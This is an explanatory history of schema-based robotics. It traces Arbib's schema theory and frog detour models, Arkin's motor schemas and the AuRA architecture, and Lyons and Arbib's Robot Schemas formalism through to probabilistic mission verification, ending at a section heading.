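# Michael Arbib's influence on schema-based robotics through Ronald Arkin and Damian Lyons

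## Arbib's schema theory and his model of the frog's detour

Schema-based robotics is an approach to robot control in which many small units of perception and action, called schemas, run side by side, and their combined output drives the robot. The approach developed in the 1980s at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst (UMass), where two doctoral students, Ronald Arkin and Damian Lyons, took a theory that Michael Arbib had developed for brains and applied it to robots. Arkin used schemas to steer mobile robots. Lyons and Arbib based a formal model of robot programs on them.

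Arbib, born in 1940, trained as a mathematician and made his career in brain theory, the attempt to explain in computational terms what brains do. He worked at UMass until 1986 and then at the University of Southern California. In *Rana computatrix to human language*, Arbib (2003) dates the start of this line of work to the late 1960s, when he responded to a well-known 1959 paper on what the frog's eye tells the frog's brain by asking what the eye tells the frog. On that view, perception exists to serve the next action, so a theory of vision must also cover how the animal moves in response to what it sees.

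### What a schema is

Before Arbib adopted the word "schema", neurologists had used it since 1911 for the brain's record of the body's posture, and psychologists since the 1930s for the way memory organises experience. Arbib set out his own version at length in his 1981 handbook chapter, *Perceptual Structures and Distributed Motor Control*. For him a schema is a unit of function, something a brain or a machine does, described without specifying where it happens.

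The two basic kinds of schema are perceptual and motor. A perceptual schema detects one sort of thing. Arbib, Metta and van der Smagt later wrote in *Neurorobotics* that its activity level represents how credible it is that the thing is present, while its other parameters represent properties such as size, location and motion. A motor schema controls one sort of action, and its activity level may represent how ready it is to take control of the movement. Perceiving five chairs in a room requires more than one copy of the chair schema, so the theory distinguishes a schema from a schema instance, an active copy tuned to one particular object.

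Conventional control theory also has feedback loops, but Arbib added a large stock of motor schemas for different skills, from climbing a tree to peeling an apple. Each motor schema depends on perceptual schemas for facts about its target. He also wanted the controllers to adapt, so in the 1981 chapter he paired a controller with an identification algorithm, which uses outgoing commands and incoming feedback to keep revising its estimate of the object. For example, when someone picks up a milk carton that turns out to be empty, the estimate of its weight has to change quickly.

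Because schemas are defined only by function, one schema may be spread over several brain regions, and one region may take part in many schemas. A schema model becomes a biological model when it includes a hypothesis about where its schemas are located in the brain, which experiments can then refute. Arbib's example is the toad, which, in what he admits is a drastic simplification, approaches small moving objects and flees large ones. A natural first guess places a small-object schema in the tectum, the main visual area of the midbrain, and a large-object schema in the pretectum, just in front of it. If so, a toad without a pretectum should still hunt small prey but ignore large objects.

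The neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied toads with this damage and found that they approached large objects as well, so Arbib revised the model. The tectal schema now responds to all moving objects and triggers approach. The pretectal schema responds to large moving objects, triggers avoidance, and inhibits approach. Recognition of small moving objects, which had looked like the simplest unit, no longer has its own schema and instead results from the interaction between the other two. The revised model accounts for only a small set of findings, but the revision shows that lesion data can refute a schema model even without a hypothesis about individual neurons.

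### Reaching for a ball

A schema does little on its own. Arbib used the term "coordinated control program" for a network of schemas that carries out a task. In his diagrams of these programs, dashed lines represent the signals by which one schema activates another, and solid lines represent data. The standard example, from the 1981 chapter, is a person reaching out to grasp an object. Arbib labelled it hypothetical, though it drew on measurements of human reaching by Marc Jeannerod and B. Biguer.

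The program starts with a visual search, guided by criteria for recognising the target. Separate perceptual schemas supply the target's location, size and orientation. Two motor schemas then run at the same time. The reaching schema uses the location to send the arm out in a fast movement. The grasping schema uses the size to open the fingers by the right amount and the orientation to rotate the hand, so the hand has the shape it needs before it reaches the target. The end of the fast movement activates the last stage of the grasp, in which the fingers close on the object under the control of touch while the arm covers the remaining distance more slowly.

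The program's timing is clever because the arm and the hand, which need different information, can work in parallel for most of the reach, and the program synchronizes them at only one point. The fast and slow phases resemble a control scheme Arbib described earlier in the chapter, in which a rapid movement made without correction brings a limb roughly into place and feedback then corrects the small remaining error.

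Any box in such a diagram can itself be a coordinated control program of finer schemas, which can be subdivided in turn until the analyst reaches identifiable neural circuits. Arbib and colleagues think the 1981 program anticipated the much later discovery that one area of the monkey's cortex is specialised for the perceptual side of grasping and another for the motor side. This counts in the program's favour, though a diagram this coarse would have been compatible with many anatomical results.

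### The computing frog

The theory's two test cases were human reaching and *Rana computatrix*, "the frog that computes". The latter is a family of models that Arbib developed with a succession of doctoral students and published mostly between 1982 and 1995. Its name echoes *Machina speculatrix*, the light-seeking robot tortoise that W. Grey Walter described in the 1950s.

Its starting point was a puzzling finding by David Ingle. When a frog is shown two flies at once, either of which would be enough to make it snap, it snaps at one of them, does nothing, or snaps at the empty space in between. Richard Didday explained the first outcome with what people now call a winner-take-all network, in which the signals for rival targets inhibit one another until, ideally, only the strongest remains. The third outcome is what happens when two commands are averaged, so it is a risk for any system that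 controls a body by adding commands together.

The next problem was how frogs deal with obstacles. A frog will often go round a paling fence to reach a worm. The most detailed behavioural data came from toads, although later accounts tend to speak only of frogs. In *Do Toads Plan Routes?*, Collett (1982) tested about 15 green toads with mealworms in a transparent container behind one or more rows of thin posts, running 50 to 100 trials for most arrangements.

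In one experiment, opaque screens hid the worms as soon as the toad had set off. At the end of the first leg of its detour, the toad still turned to face roughly the right spot, and it turned differently depending on whether the worms were 10 or 22 centimetres behind the fence. It must have registered their distance before it started.

When a 20-centimetre fence had a gap about 6 centimetres wide, the toads aimed for the gap on 90% of approaches. Collett then put a second, unbroken fence behind the first, so that the gap led nowhere, and they still aimed for it on about half the trials. They also continued to aim for it when he joined the ends of the two fences to make something close to a cage, although a toad that went in could only turn round and come out again.

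The toads could see the rear fence. When the front fence had two gaps, they preferred the one that lined up with a gap in the rear fence, even when the worms were between the two fences and the rear gap was of no use. In one such test, 68% of approaches went to the gap with another behind it, 9% went to the other gap, and the rest went straight at the prey. Collett concluded that a toad adds up its reactions to separate features of the scene, such as a gap's width and its nearness to the prey, and heads for whatever is most attractive overall. He found no sign that it works out whether the route leads to the food.

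### Adding up a detour

The first attempt at UMass to model the detour as a sum of local reactions, by S. Epstein in 1979, treated the tectum as a row of neurons, each representing a direction. A worm produces a sharp peak of excitation in its own direction, fading exponentially to either side. A fence produces a trough of inhibition slightly wider than the fence itself. If the worm is behind the fence and a little right of centre, the trough wipes out the peak, and the highest excitation left is just beyond the fence's right-hand end. A winner-take-all network then picks that direction. Collett's toads showed the same bias towards the end nearer the prey.

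Epstein's row does not represent depth, however, and a worm just in front of a fence calls for a different response from a worm well behind one. Arbib and Donald House, whose 1984 UMass dissertation was on depth perception in frogs and toads, published two models in 1987 that used separate depth maps for prey and barriers. The first keeps the general scheme of excitation, inhibition and a single winner. Its only output is a direction in which to turn, often toward the gap nearest the prey.

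The second model is the one that mattered for robots. It attaches an arrow to every point of the map, giving the direction in which the animal should move if it were at that point. Roboticists call this kind of rule a potential field, by analogy with the pull of gravity or the push between like electric charges. (Strictly, a physicist would want all the arrows to point down the slope of a single landscape. The looser usage stuck.) The prey contributes one set of arrows and each fence post contributes another, and the model adds them:

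$$\mathbf{v}(x) = \mathbf{a}(x) + \sum_i \mathbf{b}_i(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the prey's pull at $x$, and $\mathbf{b}_i(x)$ is the push from post $i$. The pull works at long range and the pushes only at short range.

An animal that starts some way back from the fence, left of the fence's middle, is at first affected only by the pull, and the arrows lead straight towards the worm. Close to the fence, the posts also affect its path. More of them stand to the animal's right than to its left, so if each one pushes it away to the side, the net push is leftwards, towards the nearer end. Once the animal is past the last post, the pushes die away and the pull bends its path in behind the fence to the worm. At no step does anything compare two routes or represent "going round" as an option, although the resulting path looks planned.

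Summaries of the model tend to omit the direction of the barrier's push. Arbib and colleagues describe the barrier's field simply as repulsion, but in Arbib's fuller account each fence post produces a mainly sideways movement, as seen from the animal. This matters in practice because a push straight back from the fence directly opposes the pull of the prey, and the animal stops where the two cancel. A sideways push leaves the forward pull mostly intact.

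Arbib and colleagues take the models' success as evidence that frogs get round obstacles reactively, without a planning system. The models alone can't establish this, since a planner could trace the same curve. Collett's cage is much better evidence, because a planner that could see the rear fence should have stayed out. Reactive behaviour can still involve memory, however. The toads that turned towards hidden worms were using a stored distance, so the worm in the field must sometimes be a remembered one. The second model can accommodate this because its arrows cover places the animal has not yet reached. Arbib and House suggested that a gerbil, which corrects its course as it runs, would use the arrows to generate whole trajectories, while a frog or toad, which commits to a movement in advance, would turn them into a map of targets.

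Rolando Lara and colleagues proposed a rival model in 1984 in which the animal explicitly recognises gaps. This is arguably closer to Collett's own summary of the toad's rule, which is to aim for a gap, counting the ends of the fence as gaps, and to aim for the prey if there is none. Arbib argues more generally that detours could have evolved when a schema for recognising barriers began to modulate an older schema for approaching prey. He does not claim that the frog's brainstem computes potential fields.

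This uncertainty about frogs mattered little to an engineer, who needs the sum to work on a robot and doesn't have to explain the brainstem. Arkin based his robot's behaviours on the second model. He also had another source for the mathematics. Roboticists such as Oussama Khatib and Bruce Krogh were using potential fields at about the same time, and in *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, Arkin (1989) calls Krogh's influence strong.

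### Who taught whom at UMass

The Laboratory for Perceptual Robotics and VISIONS were the two relevant groups at UMass. VISIONS, a computer-vision group under Edward Riseman and Allen Hanson, was named after their system for interpreting scenes. It used its own perceptual schemas to interpret pictures of natural scenes, and in its software the schemas communicated through a blackboard, a shared store that all of them could read and write. The groups also had ties to brain theory. The reference list of *The computing frog* (1987), a commentary on one of Arbib's articles, names Arbib and Hanson as editors of *Vision, Brain, and Cooperative Computation*, the book in which the detour models appeared. A robotics student at UMass could therefore have learned about schemas through either brain theory or computer vision.

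Lyons had a close link to Arbib, who was very probably his doctoral supervisor. A typescript of *RS*, the dissertation in which Lyons (1986) set out his formal model, is in Arbib's papers at the University of Southern California, in a series of dissertations by doctoral students in computer science. The catalogue entry doesn't list a supervisor. But the publication list of the Fordham Robotics and Computer Vision Lab, where Lyons later worked, includes a 1985 paper by Arbib, Thea Iberall and Lyons on coordinated control programs for the hand, so Lyons and Arbib were already writing together on Arbib's central idea before Lyons finished his dissertation.

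Arkin, by contrast, was a doctoral student of Riseman, his listed adviser. He did learn from Arbib, and his 1989 article presents the frog work as a guide for his own. His curriculum vitae, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, says he was a research assistant in both the Laboratory for Perceptual Robotics and VISIONS from September 1985 to August 1987, and Arbib left for California partway through that time. Some accounts get Arkin's adviser wrong. *Inspiration from Biology* (2001), a set of Brown University course notes, calls him one of Arbib's students, but this is a lecturer's aside about the spread of an idea and weak evidence about who signed a dissertation.

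## Arkin's motor schemas and the AuRA architecture

Arkin wanted a robot that could cross a campus or drive down a corridor and cope with people, parked cars and anything else missing from its map. In his 1989 article, he designed the part of the system that reacts to them by starting from the frog model that attaches an arrow to every point of the scene. The pull of the prey became a motor schema called move-to-goal, and the push of the fence became avoid-static-obstacle. He added other schemas, such as stay-on-path for sidewalks and halls, and avoid-moving-obstacle for people and vehicles.

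Each motor schema contains a perceptual schema that extracts only what that behaviour needs from the sensor data. Stay-on-path, for example, needs the position of the sidewalk. If a mailbox stands in the robot's way, a landmark schema can use it to work out where the robot is, while a separate instance of avoid-static-obstacle treats the mailbox as an object to steer round. No part of the program has to hold a complete description of the mailbox.

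### One vector from each schema

Every active motor schema instance outputs a single vector, which is a direction and a speed. A process called move-robot adds the vectors, makes sure the total is within the robot's limits and sends it to the motors. The robot computes only the vectors for its current position, not the whole field of arrows shown in the diagrams in Arkin's papers. Each schema therefore needs very little computation, and in principle each could run on its own processor.

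The individual rules are simple. Arkin's *Three-dimensional Motor Schema Based Navigation*, which extends the method to simulated docking in space, gives move-to-goal a constant strength at any distance. The three-dimensional counterpart of stay-on-path pushes the robot towards the centre line of a channel, with a strength that grows in proportion to the distance from that line up to the channel's edge and is fixed beyond it.

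For an obstacle, the speed of the push depends on the distance $d$ between the robot and the obstacle's centre:

$$|\mathbf{v}| = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d > S \\[4pt] G\,\dfrac{S-d}{S-R} & \text{if } R < d \le S \\[4pt] \infty & \text{if } d \le R \end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the obstacle's radius, $S$ is its sphere of influence (the distance at which the push begins) and $G$ is the gain, which sets the strength. The push points from the obstacle's centre towards the robot. It rises in a straight line from zero at distance $S$ to $G$ at the obstacle's edge, and the infinite value rules out the space inside. (The program first enlarges each obstacle to allow for the robot's size, so that it can treat the robot as a point.)

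As an illustration with made-up numbers, let $S=5$, $R=1$ and $G=2$, and let the goal pull the robot along the x-axis with strength 1.0. An obstacle centred 3 units straight ahead pushes back with strength $2 \times (5-3)/(5-1) = 1.0$. The two vectors cancel and the robot stops.

If the obstacle's centre is at $(2.4, 1.8)$ and the robot is at the origin, the distance is still 3 and the push is still 1.0, but it points along $(-0.8, -0.6)$. Adding the goal's $(1, 0)$ gives $(0.2, -0.6)$, so the robot moves mostly sideways, away from the obstacle, and slightly forward.

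Arkin dropped the frog model's mainly sideways push. In his model, obstacles push the robot straight back along the line between them, so a robot that approaches an obstacle head-on can stop.

### Doubtful obstacles

Because cameras and sonar produce false alarms, Arkin made the fields depend on the system's confidence in what it perceives. A find-obstacle schema scans part of the video image in the direction of travel. When a patch stands out from its background, the system creates a perceptual instance that keeps checking the patch and an avoid-static-obstacle instance that stays idle until the perceptual instance's confidence passes a threshold. If the patch turns out to be a shadow, the system deletes both instances and the robot does not swerve.

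Above the threshold, the push can still depend on how certain the detection is. In Arkin's simulation, the sphere of influence grew linearly with certainty above 50%, up to a maximum. In the illustration above, reducing $S$ from 5 to 4 cuts the push at distance 3 from 1.0 to about 0.67, and reducing it to 3 removes the push. The robot therefore passes closer to a doubtful object than to a definite one. Arkin made an exception for potentially fatal events, where the robot should act even on weak evidence.

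### When the vectors cancel

The standard objection to potential fields is that the vectors can sum to zero in some places, stopping the robot short of its goal. Arkin acknowledged this and offered several remedies suited to different kinds of trap.

The simplest remedy is a noise schema, which adds a small vector in a random direction and holds it long enough to shift the robot. This works when the robot has stopped head-on to an obstacle, because the balance there is unstable. If noise moves the robot 0.3 units to one side, the obstacle's push gains a sideways component of about 0.1 in the same direction, and if the goal is distant, the robot keeps sliding until it is clear. In a box canyon (a dead end with walls on three sides), the side walls push the robot back towards the middle, so a small nudge doesn't free it. For this case, Arkin set a time limit for reaching the goal, after which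 the system calls the planner for another route.

When an obstacle blocks the sidewalk, stay-on-path keeps the robot on the sidewalk while the obstacle's field pushes it back, so the robot stops. Move-robot reports the zero speed to the stay-on-path instance, which then weakens its own field, and the robot leaves the sidewalk and goes around the obstacle. Stay-on-path returns to full strength once the direction of the obstacle's push shows that the robot has passed it.

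In a corridor, the same response would drive the robot into the wall, so the instance never yields there, and the robot stops and requests a new route. The robot reacts sensibly in both places only because the planner set up the instance for a sidewalk or a corridor beforehand, since adding vectors cannot distinguish between them.

Later work at Georgia Tech, where Arkin moved in 1987, added an avoid-past schema that pushes the robot away from places it has recently visited. *AuRA (Autonomous Robot Architecture)*, a student paper by Goihman from Haifa University, reports that the group first tried the schema on a robot called George, to get it out of box canyons without calling the planner. The paper also lists sideways fields around obstacles among the remedies for dead spots. These fields bring back something close to the frog model's original push.

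### The planner above the schemas

Arkin placed the schemas inside a larger system, the Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA), because summing local pushes can't choose a route through a building. AuRA joins a conventional planner to the reactive behaviours. The project started at UMass and later moved to Georgia Tech. In *Path Planning For A Vision-Based Autonomous Robot*, Arkin (1987) calls it the UMass mobile robot architecture.

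At the top of AuRA, a mission planner sets the goals and constraints. Below it, the navigator finds a route on a stored map, which Arkin called a meadow map, and passes the route down as a series of straight legs. The map divides open ground into convex regions. A straight line between any two points in a convex region stays inside it, so the robot can cross each region directly. The original navigator searched the map with A*, a standard algorithm for finding efficient routes.

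For each leg of the route in turn, the pilot chooses the motor and perceptual schemas and sets their parameters. A motor schema manager then runs them. Meanwhile, a cartographer uses the sensor data to build a temporary map of what the robot has come across.

Planning stops when the schemas start and resumes only if they fail. The system detects failure from a very low speed or a missed deadline. Arkin and MacKenzie's *Planning to Behave* describes replanning that consults the temporary map first and the stored map only if that doesn't help. In Goihman's account, the pilot first tries to reroute the robot, then the navigator looks for a route that avoids the whole area, and as a last resort the mission planner asks the human operator to change or abandon the mission.

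The mission planner, at the top of this hierarchy, remained underdeveloped for a long time. Arkin and MacKenzie still described its full integration as ongoing research, and Goihman notes that it had served mainly as an interface to a human commander. In practice, AuRA consisted of a route planner and a set of schemas, and a person decided the robot's mission.

Arkin and Tucker Balch reviewed the architecture in 1997, and Goihman's paper uses their review to describe what had changed by then. A finite state acceptor had replaced the original pilot, which chose schemas by fixed rules. The acceptor is a diagram in which each state switches on one set of schemas and particular sensory events move the robot from one state to the next. A planner called Router had replaced A* and could adapt old routes as well as search for new ones. The group had also added several ways for the robot to adjust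 its schemas through experience.

A more speculative part was homeostatic control, modelled on the hormone system of mammals. Readings of fuel and temperature would change the relative strengths of the schemas, so a robot low on power would behave differently from a fully charged one. The group had tested this only in simulation.

Goihman also reports a criticism by James Kramer and Matthias Scheutz of the University of Notre Dame. AuRA's planner influences behaviour by switching whole sets of schemas on and off. In the worst case, every step of a plan needs its own set, and the reactive layer does little more than carry out the planner's commands. This seems a fair objection, although it matters less on a route with a few long legs, where one set of schemas can run for some time.

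### Tests in simulation and on HARV

Arkin's 1989 article describes one simulated course in detail, a sidewalk with eight obstacles and a goal at the far end. The robot moved at about one unit per second on a 64-by-64-unit grid and sampled its surroundings once a second. It created an instance of the avoidance schema for each obstacle it detected and dropped the instance once the obstacle was out of range. It reached the goal without leaving the path or hitting anything.

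The physical robot was HARV, a wheeled research vehicle made by Denning. It had ultrasonic sensors and shaft encoders, which measure how far the wheels have turned. Video processing was too slow for these runs, so they did not use the scheme of checking patches in an image. HARV had five motor schemas: move-ahead, move-to-goal, avoid-static-obstacle, noise and follow-the-leader. It did not have stay-on-path, so the runs could not test the remedy for a blocked sidewalk. The program evaluated the schemas one after another, so it had yet to gain speed from running them in parallel.

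Different combinations of schemas produced different behaviour. With avoidance alone, HARV settled where the repulsive forces balanced, and a person could herd it round the laboratory by walking up behind it. Adding noise made it wander and explore, and some observers compared it to a sheep.

The move-ahead and avoidance schemas together took the robot down the middle of a hall without a model of a hall, because avoidance pushed it away from both walls. The move-ahead heading could be wrong by up to about 45 degrees either way before the robot was likely to turn through an open door. At a closed door, the robot kept moving about until someone opened the door, and then drove through. Arkin compared this to a fly at a window. The dead spot was useful here because waiting was the right response.

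HARV's weak point was its slow sensing. It travelled at 0.3 to 0.4 feet (about 9 to 12 centimetres) per second, and a complete sonar scan took 2 to 3 seconds to collect and interpret, so the robot might move 20 to 35 centimetres between starting a scan and responding to it. It swung from side to side as it passed through tight spaces.

The sonar also could not measure anything closer than 0.9 feet, so the program had to treat every such reading as an imminent collision, which effectively made the robot almost 2 feet wider. The robot had difficulty getting through ordinary doorways without stopping. Arkin got good results with a 45-degree approach and carefully chosen gains, but a method that needs this much tuning for a door is not yet suited to general navigation.

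Arkin expected faster processing to stop the oscillation, which is plausible given the delay. The HARV runs were demonstrations, and the article gives neither the number of trials nor success rates, so it shows that the robot could do these things but not how reliably.

In *Io, Ganymede and Callisto*, Balch, Boone and colleagues describe a team of three trash-collecting robots from Georgia Tech that won the Office Cleanup event at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1994 mobile robot competition. Winning against other teams is better evidence than a laboratory run, but the schemas alone don't explain the win, because the robots also relied on colour vision, cooperation and a way of sequencing their behaviours.

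### Adding vectors or overriding them

The best-known alternative in the late 1980s was the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks of MIT published in 1986. It also controlled a robot through simple links between sensing and action that ran in parallel. Brooks arranged these behaviours in fixed layers, with avoiding objects at the bottom and tasks such as exploring higher up, and a higher layer could override signals in a lower one.

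Arkin described his system, which had no layers, as a "soup-like collection" of agents, which the robot creates and deletes as its goals and surroundings change. Nobody can know in advance how many instances will be running, because that depends on how many obstacles the robot encounters.

The two methods differ most when behaviours conflict. In the example with the off-centre obstacle, summing combined the effects of the goal and the obstacle, so the robot swerved but still moved slightly closer to the goal. If one behaviour had overridden the other, the robot would have either headed for the goal or backed away from the obstacle. Arkin criticised a system by David Payton on these grounds, because it chose between behaviours by priority and could not combine them.

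Summing also has a weakness, illustrated by the frog that snaps at the empty space between two flies. If one schema produces a command to turn left around a tree and another produces a command to turn right, their sum can send the robot toward the tree. Overriding avoids this because the robot follows only one command.

The early robots didn't settle whether motor schemas were better than subsumption. Arkin himself wrote that Brooks's robot avoided obstacles, wandered and followed walls much as HARV did. Arkin and MacKenzie later argued that subsumption was poor at using knowledge of the world and at responding to changes in what the user wants, although they granted that its early versions made some provision for world models. This is a good argument for a planner, but it doesn't favour vector sums in particular, since a planner can also be combined with subsumption. Jonathan Connell's SSS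 architecture of 1992 put a symbolic planner on top of subsumption layers.

### What Arkin owed to Krogh

Krogh's 1984 paper on generalised potential fields strongly influenced Arkin. Arkin also acknowledged a smaller debt to Lyons's tagged potential fields, a method for robot arms. He thought his own method only superficially resembled a later steering system by Krogh and Charles Thorpe. His obstacle rule was also simpler than theirs. It used a linear push instead of their cubic one, which he judged unnecessary at HARV's low speeds.

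Khatib (1986), working in parallel, controlled the tip of a robot arm with an attractive force proportional to its distance from the goal and a repulsive force from obstacle surfaces. Arkin's schemas output velocities instead of forces, and their pull toward the goal doesn't weaken as the robot gets closer. Arkin cited Khatib and Krogh for more complex versions of the mathematics but did not name Khatib as an influence. Course slides from Georgia Tech relate motor schemas to artificial potential fields and list Khatib and Krogh among the researchers behind them.

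In *Neuroscience in Motion*, a chapter in a book that Ewert and Arbib edited, Arkin says the robot system "strongly correlates" with the frog detour model. This careful wording leaves open how much came from the frog, since it would be true even if most of the equations had come from engineering. The obstacle rule, which pushes straight outwards, looks more like Khatib's repulsion from surfaces than like the sideways push of a fence post in the frog model.

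Arbib's influence is easier to see in the features that Arkin said set his system apart from Krogh and Thorpe's. Arkin gave each obstacle its own schema instance, based the strength of the response on how certain the detection was, and used the same scheme for tasks such as following a road. Arbib's schema theory already included separate instances for separate objects and an activity level that represents confidence.

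## Lyons and Arbib's Robot Schemas model of robot programs

While Arkin used schemas to steer a robot, Lyons used them to answer the more general question of what a robot program consists of. In *A formal model of computation for sensory-based robotics*, Lyons and Arbib (1989) complained that almost all robot languages were ordinary programming languages with a few special commands added. This approach makes it easy to provide an instruction such as "close the gripper", but it does little for the harder task of reading several sensors and driving several joints at the same time, because most ordinary languages of the period executed one instruction after another.

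Lyons and Arbib instead defined the most basic steps of computation based on what robots need. Their model, RS (Robot Schemas), specifies what a robot program means, and a designer can build a language on top of it. They hoped for concise, efficient programs and for definitions precise enough that a computer could check a plan or even write one. Lyons was still working on checking plans automatically nearly thirty years later.

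### Hands and port automata

The problem behind RS was controlling robot hands. Arbib, Iberall and Lyons extended the reach-and-grasp program to the fingers in 1985, and in 1987 they published a chapter on schemas that combine vision and touch. They treated a group of fingers that work as a unit as one "virtual finger". When a person holds a mug by its handle, for example, two fingers hooked through the handle can count as one virtual finger and the thumb pressing on top as another. A bigger handle may need three fingers in the first group, so the controllers have to regroup the fingers for each grasp.

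Arbib's diagrams could show such a program in outline, but they did not specify what happens if, for example, a touch signal arrives before the controller that needs it has started.

The mathematics for settling such questions already existed at UMass. In 1983 Martha Steenstrup, Arbib and Ernest Manes published an algebra of port automata. A port automaton is a machine with internal states and named input and output ports. Its rules determine which values it can send or accept in each state and which state comes next. Other machines cannot inspect or alter its state and can only exchange messages with it through the ports. From the outside, two connected port automata behave like one larger port automaton.

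Lyons and Arbib defined RS in terms of these machines. Arbib therefore contributed both the idea of a schema and the mathematics that made it exact.

### Schemas, instances and connections

In RS, a schema is a generic description of a computing agent's ports, internal variables and behaviour. As in Arbib's theory, only instances of a schema are active. A hand with twelve joints might need one joint-controller schema but twelve instances, each with its own target angle.

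A connection links an output port of one instance to an input port of another. A controller's description refers only to its own ports, so a designer can replace a real sensor with a simulated one without changing the controller.

A network of connected instances can also serve as a schema, which Lyons and Arbib called an assemblage. It has ports and a behaviour like any other schema, so a designer can build a finger from joints and a hand from fingers. RS thus made the nesting in Arbib's coordinated control programs precise.

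Suppose three instances, a sensor, a controller and a motor, control one joint (this example is not Lyons and Arbib's own). The sensor sends the joint's current angle to the controller. The controller subtracts it from the target angle, multiplies the difference by a gain and sends the result to the motor, which turns the joint by that many degrees.

With a target of 30°, a reading of 20° and a gain of 0.5, the first command is $0.5 \times (30-20) = 5°$. If the joint moves as commanded, the next reading is 25° and the next command is 2.5°. The error halves each time and falls below 0.1° after seven rounds. A designer could package the three instances as a single "joint" assemblage, and the rest of the hand would then connect to it only through the port that accepts the target.

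### What Arkin took from Lyons

Arkin drew on Lyons's 1986 dissertation. In his 1989 article, Arkin wrote that robotics had almost as many definitions of a schema as developers, and he quoted five from various fields, including Arbib's and one from a dictionary. He thought Lyons's definition, "a generic specification of a computing agent", was among the simplest. It suited his work because each of his motor schemas represented a generic behaviour.

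Arkin also needed a way for schemas to exchange information, for example so that move-robot could signal to stay-on-path that the robot had stopped. He treated either Lyons's messages between connected ports or the VISIONS blackboard as adequate for this.

Arkin did not use the port automata, which he did not need for adding vectors. But without a formal definition of the program, the only way he could find out whether a combination of schemas worked was to run it, in simulation or on the robot HARV.

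### Describing the surroundings as a program

Lyons moved to Philips's laboratory in Briarcliff Manor, New York, where he kept developing the formal side of the model. By the early 1990s, some researchers had given up explicit plans and programmed behaviour directly, because standard plans could not cope with unexpected events. In *Representing and analyzing action plans as networks of concurrent processes*, Lyons (1993) argued that researchers who used plans and those who did not were writing much the same kind of program, with loops, conditions, requests for sensor data and parts that run at the same time. He thought such programs were too complicated to check by intuition alone.

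Lyons proposed describing the robot's surroundings in the same way as its plan, as a network of processes. This makes it possible to analyse the plan and the world as one interacting system. He used the example of kitting (collecting the parts for a product) with mixed batches, and described a robot cell that his group had built to do it. In *Exploiting patterns of interaction to achieve reactive behavior*, Lyons and Hendriks (1995) then presented a planning method that lets a robot use regular patterns in its surroundings to achieve its goals.

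Lyons built these networks with operators that combine small processes into larger ones. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, use three in the later version of the notation:

- $P \,;\, Q$ runs $P$ and then $Q$.
- $P \mid Q$ runs both at once and ends when both have ended.
- $P \,\#\, Q$ runs both at once and ends as soon as either one does.

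The last operator is useful for robots. If $P$ makes the robot wander around a room and $Q$ waits for the camera to detect a target, $P \,\#\, Q$ stops the wandering when the target appears. Conditions don't need a separate operator. A process that tests a condition ends normally if the condition is true and aborts if it is false, and an abort cancels whatever follows the process in the sequence.

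In this notation, the joint controller is

$$\mathbf{Control}\langle g\rangle = \mathbf{In}\langle \textit{angle}\rangle\langle x\rangle \;;\; \mathbf{Out}\langle \textit{turn},\, k(g-x)\rangle \;;\; \mathbf{Control}\langle g\rangle$$

It accepts a reading $x$ through the port *angle*, sends $k(g-x)$ through the port *turn*, and starts again with the same target $g$. Here $k$ is the gain.

### Checking a mission before the robot runs it

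Lyons later moved to Fordham University and worked with Arkin on predicting whether a robot would complete a mission. *Designing Autonomous Robot Missions with Performance Guarantees* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2012) describes part of a three-year project for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency on searches for weapons of mass destruction, where a robot may get only one attempt. The notation had become PARS, the Process Algebra for Robot Schemas, and was still based on port automata.

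In MissionLab, a graphical toolkit from Arkin's group, an operator draws the mission as a diagram of behaviours and the sensor events that switch between them. A translator converts the diagram into PARS, which represents Arkin's motor schemas as communicating processes in the tradition of RS. For example, the behaviour for driving to a waypoint becomes four parallel processes. Three are Arkin's goal, obstacle and noise schemas, and the fourth combines their vectors with equal weights.

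Automatic translation matters because people who rewrite a program by hand for a checking tool can introduce mistakes, and the tool then checks the wrong program. Lyons and Arkin's group still translated its first two full test missions by hand. *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions*, by O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues, describes a system that translates missions automatically.

Another group takes a similar precaution with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. Its tool, *SkiNet-Sim* (2026), generates the net from the same specification file used to generate the robot's control code, and shows the user code that may prevent the mission from finishing.

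The operator also chooses models of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings, and sets a criterion, such as an 80% chance of reaching a room within a time limit. Many checking tools leave out the surroundings. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a bomb-disposal robot, where checking only the program can confirm that the robot cuts the wire, but not that the bomb fails to explode.

### From a loop to a probability

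Model checking, the usual way to check a program automatically, explores every state the system can reach. The number of states grows very fast as variables are added. Ten variables with ten possible values each allow ten billion combinations, and a robot's continuous position adds even more. VIPARS, the group's checking program, avoids this problem by using the fact that behaviour-based programs consist mostly of loops that sense and respond.

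VIPARS first merges the loops of the controller, robot, sensors and surroundings into one. It matches each outgoing message with the process that receives it until it finds a repeating pattern, and fails if there is none. A process that exchanges two messages for every one that another handles goes round its loop twice. VIPARS then derives a function that converts the values at the start of one round into those at the start of the next.

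For the joint with a gain of 0.5 and a target of 30°, that function is

$$f(x) = x + 0.5(30-x) = 15 + 0.5x$$

Checking the program means applying $f$ repeatedly. A real joint does not move exactly as commanded, so suppose each movement has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1°, and the sensor is perfect. The angle then becomes a probability distribution:

| Round | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Chance of being within 2° of target |
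|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0° | 1.00° | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27.5° | 1.12° | 33% |
| 3 | 28.75° | 1.15° | 74% |
| 4 | 29.4° | 1.15° | 87% |
| Long run | 30.0° | 1.15° | 92% |

If the operator requires an 80% chance of being that close, the joint fails at round 3 and passes at round 4. It never meets a 95% requirement, because each movement adds a new error.

VIPARS does this for a robot's position, which it represents as a weighted mixture of bell curves. Obstacles that may or may not be present complicate the calculation, because part of the distribution represents cases in which the robot senses an obstacle and swerves, and the rest represents cases in which it drives straight on. The obstacle's push should affect only the first part, but the original method did not preserve the link between each position and its sensor reading. Lyons and colleagues fixed this by giving each bell curve a label,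 which they call a colour, and combining only curves whose colours match.

### Predictions and physical runs

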